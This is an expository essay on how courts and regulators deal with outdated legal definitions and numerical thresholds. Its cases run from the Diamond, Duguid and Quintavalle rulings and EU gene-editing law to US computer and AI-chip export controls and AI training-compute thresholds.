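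The trial judge had followed the Act's purpose, reasoning that if hard drives did not count, any manufacturer could escape the Act by passing music through a computer first, which would "effectively eviscerate" it. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but found that Congress seemed to have designed the Act with this loophole. A Senate report stated that the typical personal computer would fall outside the definition. Diamond produced an affidavit from a participant in the negotiations, and argued that the computer industry would have fought the bill without this exclusion. MP3 files also generally carried no copyright codes, so a Rio with the required system would have had none to read.

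Personal computers with hard drives were common in 1992, so the gap was in the Act from the start. It mattered little until MP3 compression shrank music files to about a twelfth of their size and the internet made them easy to send. The law firm note *I'm in Love with My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz) describes a later case about car stereos that copy CDs onto a built-in hard drive. The court cited *Diamond* and reached the same result because the drive also contained programs.

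### Text messages and the definition of an autodialer

In 1991 telemarketers had machines that dialled numbers at random or in sequence. The machines could ring emergency lines by accident, or occupy every line of a business whose numbers were consecutive. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of that year prohibits calls to mobile phones and certain other lines from an "automatic telephone dialing system" unless the recipient has consented. The Act defines such a system as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and can dial those numbers. Telemarketers have since moved to software that calls chosen people from lists and needs no generator.

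Facebook sent Noah Duguid text messages warning him that someone had tried to log in to his account. He had no account, and may have been given a mobile number that once belonged to a Facebook user. Unable to stop the messages, he sued. Facebook's equipment stored numbers and texted them automatically but did not generate them. It was therefore an autodialer only if the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applied to "produce" and not to "store". Six federal appeals courts had split evenly on this question.

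In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for eight of them, reasoned that a phrase at the end of a list normally applies to the whole list, and that the comma supported this reading. She admitted that people do not usually speak of storing numbers with a generator, but cited patents from as early as 1988 for devices that did so. She also objected that nearly every modern mobile phone can store and dial numbers, so under Duguid's reading an ordinary owner could owe $500 for an unwanted automatic reply, or $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

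Duguid argued that number generators were a "senescent" technology and that the Act had to adapt. Justice Sotomayor replied that his "quarrel is with Congress". Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but doubted the grammatical rule the majority relied on. One of his counterexamples was "She likes to swim and run wearing track spikes", in which "wearing track spikes" describes only the running.

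In *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, the law professor Amanda Shanor explains that the decision left the now dominant method of calling targeted customers outside the autodialer ban. VOA reported that two Democratic legislators complained the decision would let companies assault the public with unwanted calls and texts.

Another part of the same Act has aged much better. It restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", whatever equipment places them. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) declared that an AI-generated voice is "artificial", so a phrase from 1991 now applies to calls with cloned voices. This provision refers to what the person answering hears, which has changed far less than dialling equipment.

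### An embryo created without fertilisation

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later developed cell nuclear replacement, the cloning technique that produced Dolly the sheep. They replace the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with the nucleus of a cell from a donor's body, then stimulate the egg to divide. If this works with human cells, it produces a live human embryo without fertilisation.

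Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the ProLife Alliance, asked the courts to declare that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 did not cover cloned embryos. The High Court agreed in November 2001. Its ruling would have left human cloning without a regulator, and within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency Act that banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman. The Court of Appeal then reversed the ruling by reading extra words into the 1990 Act's definition of an embryo, so that fertilisation had to be complete only if the embryo was produced by fertilisation.

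In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), the House of Lords, then the highest court, reached the same result for different reasons. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos outside the body and had assumed that fertilisation was the only way to make one. He read "where fertilisation is complete" as setting when the law began to apply to an embryo, not which kinds of embryo it covered. Lord Steyn added that courts should normally treat an Act as "always speaking", which means applying it to present-day conditions. Lord Bingham illustrated the limits of this approach by explaining that an old Act about dogs could cover an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog, but could never cover cats.

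The judges were stricter with another clause of the same Act, which forbade licences for "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo". Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning*, a commentary from a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics, says Parliament intended this clause to outlaw human cloning. But the technique scientists later developed starts with an egg, and the Lords held that the ban did not apply. In the same judgment, they read the general word "embryo" broadly enough to cover a new technique, but did not do the same for the description of a laboratory procedure.

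The regulator could therefore license research on cloned embryos. The *Fifth Report* of the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology summarises the ruling as giving the regulator authority over human embryos, whether created by fertilisation or nuclear transfer. Progress Educational Trust noted that the opposite ruling would have left non-reproductive cloning effectively unregulated.

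Critics dispute Lord Bingham's account of what Parliament knew. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, some forms of mammalian cloning were well known by 1990, and a 1984 official report had discussed creating embryos without fertilisation. Parliament could have covered them, which weakens the claim that nobody foresaw the problem. But Parliament tried to ban the one form of cloning it described, so it is hard to believe it wanted to leave other forms unregulated. In 2008, Parliament settled the matter by removing fertilisation from the definition.

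### Gene-edited crops in the European Union

EU Directive 2001/18 requires a risk assessment and an authorisation before anyone releases a genetically modified organism (GMO). It defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". An annex exempts organisms produced by "mutagenesis". In 2001, mutagenesis mostly meant exposing seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals to cause many random mutations, then keeping the few plants with useful ones.

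*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) dates the gene-editing tool CRISPR to 2012. CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place, and when the cell repairs the cut, it often leaves a small mutation that radiation could also have caused. Breeders could reasonably call this mutagenesis. A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and several other groups argued in the French courts that the exemption should not cover it, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

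In July 2018 the Court limited "mutagenesis" in the exemption to the older techniques. It disagreed with Michal Bobek, the Advocate General who advised it, who thought that the exemption was not limited to the techniques of 2001. The directive's preamble explains the exemption by referring to techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record. The new techniques had no such record. The Court thought that they might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that exempting them would undermine the directive's aim of preventing harm before it occurs.

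In this case, a purposive reading narrowed the meaning of a word that marked an exemption, so the law came to cover more. As a result, a plant bred with radiation needs no GMO authorisation, but a plant with the same mutation made with CRISPR does. This is over-inclusive if the risk depends on the finished plant. It is easier to defend if the risk comes from unintended effects of a technique that regulators do not yet know well.

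The EU's legislators took almost eight years to respond. According to the European Commission (2026), governments asked for a study in November 2019, the Commission published it in April 2021 and proposed new rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the ruling. Until then, gene-edited plants remain subject to the old GMO rules.

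The new regulation creates two categories of plants. Category 1 plants have changes that are limited in number and type and could also have come from conventional breeding. After an official check, they are exempt from GMO law. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and still need authorisation (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1.

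Parliament describes this as a shift from how a plant was made to what it is genetically. The shift is partial, because the regulation still applies only to plants made by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, which inserts genes from the same or a closely related species. Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out that the EU still has no comparable route for gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms. The new definition can also become outdated. For example, the Commission's 2023 proposal allowed at most 20 genetic changes in category 1, a technical limit that may look arbitrary once breeders routinely make more.

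### Why some definitions stretched and others did not

In each dispute, the reading that the court rejected had a consequence that the judges found hard to accept.

| Dispute | Rejected reading | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Diamond* | A hard drive can be a musical recording | Undoes a compromise with the computer industry, with little effect on MP3 copying |
| *Duguid* | Any device that stores and dials numbers is an autodialer | Turns nearly all mobile phones into autodialers |
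| *Quintavalle* | Only a fertilised egg can become a legal embryo | Leaves research on cloned embryos unregulated |
| *Confédération paysanne* | All mutagenesis is exempt, including new kinds | Exempts edited crops before they have a safety record |

Consequences alone do not explain the results, since the reading in *Duguid* also left a large gap in coverage. The two definitions also differ in what they cover without their technical phrases. Without "where fertilisation is complete", the 1990 Act would cover live human embryos outside the body, which is close to what Parliament wanted to regulate. The telephone Act would cover almost anything with a contact list if "using a random or sequential number generator" were removed. Only that phrase separated telemarketing equipment from ordinary phones, so the Court could hardly ignore it.

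*Diamond* is an exception to this pattern. Without the exclusion for objects that contain programs, the statute would still have described a sensible category of music recorders. But the legislative record showed that Congress had chosen to leave computers out, and judges are more willing to correct an oversight than to change a compromise that legislators agreed to.

It also matters who handles the new cases that a wider reading covers. In 2005 the House of Lords read the law broadly in another case called *Quintavalle*, about testing embryos to find a tissue match for a sick sibling. Progress Educational Trust's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means* attributes that reading partly to the view that Parliament had set up a regulator to make informed judgements as technology developed. When British judges widened the meaning of "embryo", they put cloning research under an expert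 body that could refuse a licence or attach conditions. A wider reading of "autodialer" would instead have exposed companies and phone owners directly to lawsuits for fixed sums.

Legal tradition also has some influence. In recent decades American courts have given more weight to text, and British and EU courts to purpose, but the difference is one of degree. The American trial judge in *Diamond*, for example, wanted to follow the Act's purpose. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, said in a speech that British courts see themselves as faithful agents of Parliament. He added that legislation does not usually have its purpose "branded on its forehead", so judges inevitably have a role in determining it.

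In all four disputes, at least one judge or official adviser to the court disagreed with the final reading, so even a manufacturer or researcher who had taken good legal advice at the start could easily have guessed wrong.

### Eskridge and Calabresi on outdated statutes

The American scholar William Eskridge has argued that judges should do more to keep statutes current. In *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, a 1987 article that he later expanded into a book, he wrote that judges should consider the text, what the legislature originally expected, and how society and the law have changed since. A clear and recent text should normally prevail, but later developments should carry more weight when a statute is old, its wording is general, and circumstances have changed in ways its drafters did not foresee.

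Eskridge's approach is less radical than its name suggests, and it fits most of these results. "Embryo" was a general word in an Act that had fallen behind the science. The music Act was seven years old, detailed and negotiated. *Duguid* is harder to fit, because the statute was 30 years old and the technology had changed completely, but the Court considered the text clear. It also cited a later textbook by Eskridge to support its argument about the comma.

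Guido Calabresi proposed a bolder solution in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982). Legislatures pass many more laws than they revisit, so a statute can stay in force long after it has lost majority support. Calabresi suggested that courts should have the power to treat such a statute like one of their own outdated precedents. They could revise it, refuse to apply it, or threaten to do so unless the legislature reconsidered. He thought this more honest than pretending that the old words had always had the meaning a court now wanted. American courts have not adopted this general power. It would also have done little for Duguid, who needed the court to extend a statute, because the power to set one aside is most useful against laws that cover too much.

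Critics often object to both scholars on grounds of democratic authority. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a pro-business advocacy group, urged the Supreme Court in *Duguid* to follow the text even when a law regulates fast-moving technology. Its lawyer argued that judges may not rewrite a law just because they think a new technology needs regulating at once. Legislators voted for particular words, sometimes in exchange for concessions elsewhere, and groups will be less willing to compromise if a court may later cancel what they gained. Eskridge would answer that a literal reading is not neutral either, since nobody in the Congress of 1991 voted to leave targeted mass texting alone when it did not yet exist. This reply is good where legislators overlooked something but poor where they made a deliberate choice, as they did with computers in the music Act.

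The objection from fair notice is strongest when a new interpretation exposes people to financial liability or punishment, because courts usually apply their interpretations to past conduct. Suppose a company read the autodialer definition, saw that its system had no number generator, and sent a million texts without consent. If a court then widened the definition, the company would owe at least $500 million, at $500 per text. The objection has much less force in a case like *Quintavalle*, where the claimant asked for a ruling on what the law covered and nobody faced prosecution. Courts could reduce the problem by applying a new reading only to future conduct, but American courts seldom do so when they interpret statutes.

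### What *Loper Bright* changed for US agencies

Agencies also reinterpret definitions, and for 40 years American courts gave them considerable freedom to do so. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, a court had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if the court would have preferred another. In that case, the Environmental Protection Agency had changed its definition of a "stationary source" of air pollution so that it could mean a whole factory rather than each piece of equipment inside it, and the Court upheld the change.

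Agency interpretation made it easy to change what a definition covered, but the changes did not always last. The FCC classified cable broadband as an "information service" in 2002, moved broadband to the more heavily regulated category of "telecommunications service" in 2015, moved it back in 2017 and reversed itself again in 2024. The statutory definitions did not change during that time. The FCC also tried to update the autodialer definition in 2003, when it ruled that software that dials from lists could qualify because the industry had stopped relying on random numbers. The Supreme Court's reading of the definition in *Duguid* undid most of that ruling.

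In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law was passed and has kept to it since. An agency that gives an old word a new meaning to suit a new technology is therefore least likely to persuade them. In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to reject the FCC's latest classification of broadband.

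Some drift remains possible. The Court regards a statute's meaning as fixed when Congress enacts it, but that meaning can still apply to new things, so the FCC's ruling on AI-generated voices may survive. Congress can also expressly authorise an agency to define a term, and judges then check only that the agency has stayed within its authority and given good reasons. In 2025 the Supreme Court further weakened the agencies' position in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a dispute about whether an online fax service counts as a "telephone facsimile machine". The Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the telephone Act, so companies may face different readings of the same definition in different courts until a higher court settles the matter.

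### A number leaves little to reinterpret

Judges can stretch "embryo" because people can reasonably disagree about what the word includes, but they can't stretch 60 or 250. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a federal law required owners of mining claims to file a document each year "prior to December 31". A Nevada family filed on 31 December and lost ten claims. Congress had very probably meant the end of the year, but the Supreme Court held that a deadline has to be arbitrary to work, and that judges who forgave one day would have no principled place to stop.

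The Court applied similar reasoning to a technical limit in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). The Clean Air Act requires permits for facilities that can emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant". These limits suit pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which only large plants emit in such quantities, but even a moderately large building with a boiler can emit 250 tons of carbon dioxide. Once the EPA began to regulate greenhouse gases, it estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 to nearly 82,000 a year. It therefore raised the limit for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons.

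The Court struck this down. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was hard to imagine a less ambiguous statutory term than a precise numerical threshold. But the Court solved most of the problem by reinterpreting the words next to the number, holding that "any air pollutant" in this part of the Act did not include greenhouse gases. Facilities that needed a permit anyway because of other pollutants could still face limits on their greenhouse gases. Those facilities accounted for about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, while the EPA's approach would have covered 86%.

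Judges would have similar options with an AI law that applies above 10^26 operations. They could decide what counts as "training", or when two versions are the same "model", and either ruling might bring some models in or leave others out. They could not read the number as 10^25 because developers need less computation than before, or as 10^27 because ordinary models have grown. A ruling on the words would also change coverage only once, in whatever dispute reached a court, while the computation that developers use can grow several-fold every year.

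## Numerical limits overtaken by growth: export controls on computers and chips

The officials who administer a law can often replace an outdated number, though courts can do little about one. The United States tried this with its export controls on computers, which are the closest precedent for AI compute thresholds because they also used a measure of computation as a proxy for danger. Between 1992 and 2002 the licensing limit rose almost a thousandfold, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). But some new limits were out of date before they took effect, and in 2006 the government stopped using MTOPS. Controls on AI chips have since gone through a similar cycle in much less time.

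Militaries use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines, and to break codes. A manufacturer can work out how fast a machine is, even though an exporter cannot see what a foreign buyer will calculate with it. MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) is a measure of speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations.

### How the MTOPS figure was calculated

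From August 1991, exporters rated computers by their "composite theoretical performance". For each arithmetic unit in the machine, they worked out

T = R × (1/3 + W/96)

where R is the number of operations the unit can complete per second, in millions, and W is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A 64-bit operation therefore counts as one, and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. If several units shared the same memory, the exporter counted the fastest in full and each of the others at 75%.

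Intel's Pentium III Xeon, a 1999 server chip, ran at 550 million cycles per second. It had one unit for addition and one for multiplication, each able to complete two 32-bit operations per cycle. Each unit alone scored 550 × 2 × 2/3 = 733 MTOPS, but every unit after the first added only 550, so the chip scored 733 + 550 = 1,283. A computer with eight of these chips had 16 units and scored 733 + (15 × 550) = 8,983. These results match the manufacturers' ratings in *Export Controls* (1999) by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office).

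Nobody had to run a program to obtain this number, and an official could check it from the design. But it described only a theoretical maximum. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) points out that the figure depended heavily on the chip's clock speed and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that computers with the same rating could differ in real performance by a factor of two.

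### The limits from 1992 to 2006

Western countries first coordinated these controls through CoCom, a Cold War committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has agreed common lists of sensitive goods since 1996 but leaves licensing decisions to each member. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how hard it was to agree on even one number. When the United States raised its limit to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993 under a separate agreement with Japan, Japan objected and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

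In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, to which the government allowed computer exports but with more caution. The table shows the limits for these countries. The notice level is the speed above which exporters had to tell the government before a sale, even if they did not need a licence. The dates for 1999 to 2001 come mainly from official notices, including the Federal Register's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and a collection of updates from the Bureau of Industry and Security headed *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006).

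| Announced | Licence limit (MTOPS) | Notice level (MTOPS) and start date | Ordinary computers at about that time (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | None | Intel 386 chip: about 6 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | None | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | 2,000, from February 1998 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | 6,500, from January 2000 | Single desktop chips: 1,710 to 2,469 |
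| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | 12,500, from 14 August 2000 | AMD Athlon chip: 2,282 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000, from 26 February 2001 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000, from 20 March 2001 | Eight-chip computer: about 26,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000, from March 2002 | Intel Itanium server chip: about 6,500 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops, from April 2006 | New desktops in 2004: 6,000 to 12,000 |

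In 1992 the licence limit was about 32 times the rating of an Intel 386, and in 2002 it was about 29 times the rating of an Itanium. Officials therefore roughly kept pace with the industry over the decade, although the two chips are not perfectly comparable. The lag is clearer in the notice level, which Congress had made slow to change.

### Waiting periods that outlasted the numbers

In November 1997 President Clinton signed a defence authorisation act that tightened the controls. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997) attributes the change to reports that Russia and China had got around the existing rules. In one case, Russia had installed 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons centre after the United States refused to license similar sales.

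The act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notice level, but had to send Congress a report on whether other countries sold such computers, and on the computers' military uses and how those would affect national security. The new level took effect only 180 days after the report. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

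By October 1999 two desktop chips, AMD's Athlon at 2,130 MTOPS and Motorola's G4 at 2,469, each exceeded the notice level on its own. The president had reported a new level of 6,500 to Congress in July, but it could not apply until January. Until then, a company selling a single fast desktop to a customer in Israel had to file a notice and wait.

In two later revisions, officials decided that the new level was too low before any exporter could use it. The level of 12,500 announced in February 2000 took effect on 14 August, eleven days after the White House had announced that it would be raised to 28,000. The level of 28,000 took effect on 26 February 2001 and lasted 22 days.

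The delay applied to the notice level, but the president could often raise the licence limit at once. Between October 2000 and February 2001, for example, an exporter could send a 15,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China without a licence, but still had to give notice. Raising the licence limit sooner reduced the harm from the delay, though it left exporters with two different thresholds for the same machine.

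From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved the export of 4,092 computers and upgrades above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. GAO found that 141 of them, or 3.4%, had required a licence in circumstances that suggested a military or otherwise sensitive buyer. That is only an indication of risk, but it suggests that by then the limit covered far more sales than it needed to.

Officials also left some outdated numbers in the rules. One rule required 30 days' notice to Congress before the government licensed controlled computers for military or police buyers in countries that supported terrorism, but exempted machines of up to 500 MTOPS. The exemption mattered while controls started at 260 MTOPS, but once they started at 2,000, no controlled computer was slow enough to qualify. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer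 Performance* (2006), officials "repeatedly overlooked" the figure when they raised the main limit, and removed it only in 2006.

### Limits that followed the market

According to their reports to Congress, officials based the limits on which computers were too widely available to control. The 1999 report concluded that militaries used computers of every speed, so no limit could separate harmless machines from militarily useful ones. Officials set the civilian limit at 12,300 MTOPS because they expected an eight-chip Pentium computer to reach 12,251 by mid-2000. A year later they chose 28,000 because they expected the next generation to reach 26,000.

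This approach is reasonable if foreign buyers can get the same computers elsewhere, because controls then reduce exporters' sales without denying anyone a machine. GAO doubted that they could, since American companies and their partners dominated most of the market, and Germany and Japan had their own export controls. Officials had also never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The Defense Department expected manufacturers to produce millions of four- and eight-chip computers, but an industry study the department had used predicted sales of fewer than 200,000 eight-chip machines in 2000.

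The reports also contained little about military uses. GAO counted 22 applications in the August 2000 report, while a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. None of the reports assessed what would happen if China or Russia ran them.

The increase to 190,000 was the clearest case of a limit raised too soon. The administration expected ten companies to sell large numbers of servers with 32 Itanium chips in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten was making such a server, and a market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. The forecast had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not checked it independently. GAO called the increase premature. The other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000 at the time, and raised it to 190,000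 that December.

A revision tied to the market can therefore be too slow or too fast, and it can ignore the harm the limit was meant to prevent. In a 2001 study, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. Such computers were no less useful to them when faster desktops went on sale. Raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS reduced over-inclusion but increased under-inclusion by an amount that officials never estimated.

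### Clusters of ordinary machines

A more basic problem was that buyers could connect ordinary computers into a cluster, where each computer works on part of a large calculation and exchanges results with the others over a network. Forty chips rated at 1,750 MTOPS each have a combined theoretical speed of 70,000 MTOPS, although they lose some of it while waiting for data from each other. Exporters shipped and rated each machine separately, so none came near the limit.

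An advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. This was two and a half times the limit the president announced in August 2000. Clemson University in the United States and a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, both had clusters of this type. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

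A cluster was an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not offer capabilities comparable to those of supercomputers. The State Department nevertheless argued in 2002 that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control. Clusters seem to have made the controls ineffective for calculations that divide easily into separate parts, and less effective for the rest.

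No limit could solve this, because the rules measured single machines. A limit low enough to stop people from buying the parts of a cluster would have covered every office computer, and any higher limit let people buy them. The government raised the limit to 85,000 in January 2001, partly because of clusters. This made the rules more consistent but did not keep anyone from getting a cluster.

Experts suggested several other measures, though none would have stopped clustering either. Regulators could count the chips in a computer, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They could use Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of equations, but manufacturers might design machines around the test. They could control only computers fast enough to enter the published list of the world's 500 fastest, so that the limit would rise automatically.

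### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance" (APP), which the United States adopted in April 2006. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second.

The old formula had two faults that a higher limit could not correct. It counted short operations, which manufacturers had added to cheap chips to speed up video and sound. The Pentium III Xeon's entire rating above came from 32-bit arithmetic, which is less useful for scientific work. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, counting short operations overstated the scientific power of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. The formula also undervalued vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a long list of numbers. These mattered more to national security than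 ordinary computers did.

The new formula counts only 64-bit or longer additions and multiplications:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is the number of such operations each processor can complete per second, in trillions, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The weights roughly reflect how much of its theoretical speed each type achieved in practice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives several examples. One AMD Opteron processor completes two operations per cycle at 2.6 billion cycles per second, which gives 0.0052 teraflops and 0.00156 weighted teraflops (WT). One processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, reaches about 0.018 teraflops and 0.0163 WT. The Cray processor is about three and a half times as fast as the Opteron but scores more than ten times as high.

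The change let regulators concentrate on a few specialised machines. They set the limit at 0.75 WT and expected licence applications for fast computers to fall by about 90%, although this meant only six fewer applications in six months. The formula was also easier to use, because exporters could usually find the figures they needed in the manufacturer's published literature.

But APP did not solve the problem of clusters. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 Opteron processors scores about 1.6 WT and needs a licence, because specially designed hardware connects the processors. If a buyer connects the same 1,024 processors with ordinary Ethernet cables, the system scores 0.00624 WT, the rating of one four-processor computer, however many computers the cluster contains. Regulators knew this, and chose 0.75 WT partly because China already had fast clusters of its own, so they had largely stopped trying to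 control what people could build from ordinary parts.

The government took more than ten years to replace MTOPS after a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments judged it a poor measure in 1995. In 2002 the Secretary of Commerce told GAO that changing the measure would require a new statute. But in 2006 President Bush reported the new limit to Congress under the existing 1997 act, which still expressed its limit in MTOPS. The new limit also became outdated. Wassenaar members agreed to raise it in December 2009, but the president's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to an official rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

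### AI chips designed to fall below the limits

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. APP was unsuitable for this because it ignored operations on short numbers, and AI models mostly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Regulators had ranked scientific computers more accurately in 2006 by ignoring those operations, but the same choice would have left out most of an AI chip's computing power.

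The new rule therefore multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included the second condition because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. A separate provision covered chips destined for supercomputers in China. It measured the whole installation, which the computer rules had not done for ordinary clusters.

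Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified its faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. Slower connections between chips hinder training, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less.

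| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Connection to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Covered from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Covered from late 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 3,350 | Covered from late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | about 4,000 | Covered from April 2025 |

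In the 1990s, ordinary computers grew past the limits without anyone intending it, whereas Nvidia designed products to stay just below a published number. Raising the number cannot correct both problems, because growth makes a fixed limit over-inclusive and deliberate design of this sort makes it under-inclusive.

In October 2023 the Bureau removed the condition about connection speed, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 needed a licence too.

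The density limit addressed clustering, in which buyers connect several weaker chips to match a stronger one. Suppose a manufacturer splits the A100's design, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, into two equal chips. Each chip scores 2,496, well below 4,800, and a buyer can connect two of them to recover most of the original's power. But each chip also has half the area, so its density stays at about 6.0 and it still needs a licence. Splitting the design into four would avoid the rule, because each chip would score only 1,248, but buyers would then have to connect many more chips.

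The Bureau also set a second group of limits for less powerful data-centre chips. One applied to chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and another to chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the score threshold in the first limit and the density threshold in the second.

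The H20's processing score was only about 15% of the H100's, but its memory was faster, and memory speed often determines how fast a model can answer questions. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and its arithmetic units may be idle during the read. The H20 was therefore much weaker than the H100 for training but competitive for inference, which became more important after 2022 as models began to produce many more tokens for each answer.

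In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. That summer it agreed to grant licences. In January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800, meets both conditions, while its newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, meets neither.

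The new ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 of 2022. The increase reflected both the faster chips that had appeared since then and a political decision to sell China more of them. The memory condition, which is a change of metric, came more than three years after the first rule.

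## How AI laws set and count a training-compute threshold

When governments began to regulate advanced AI models in 2023, they again used a measure of computation as a proxy for danger. This time they counted the total operations used to train a model, whatever the speed of the chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set it at 10^25.

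Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Running at 40% of their rated speed, that many chips need about 18 days to perform 10^25 operations and about six months to perform 10^26.

### The thresholds compared

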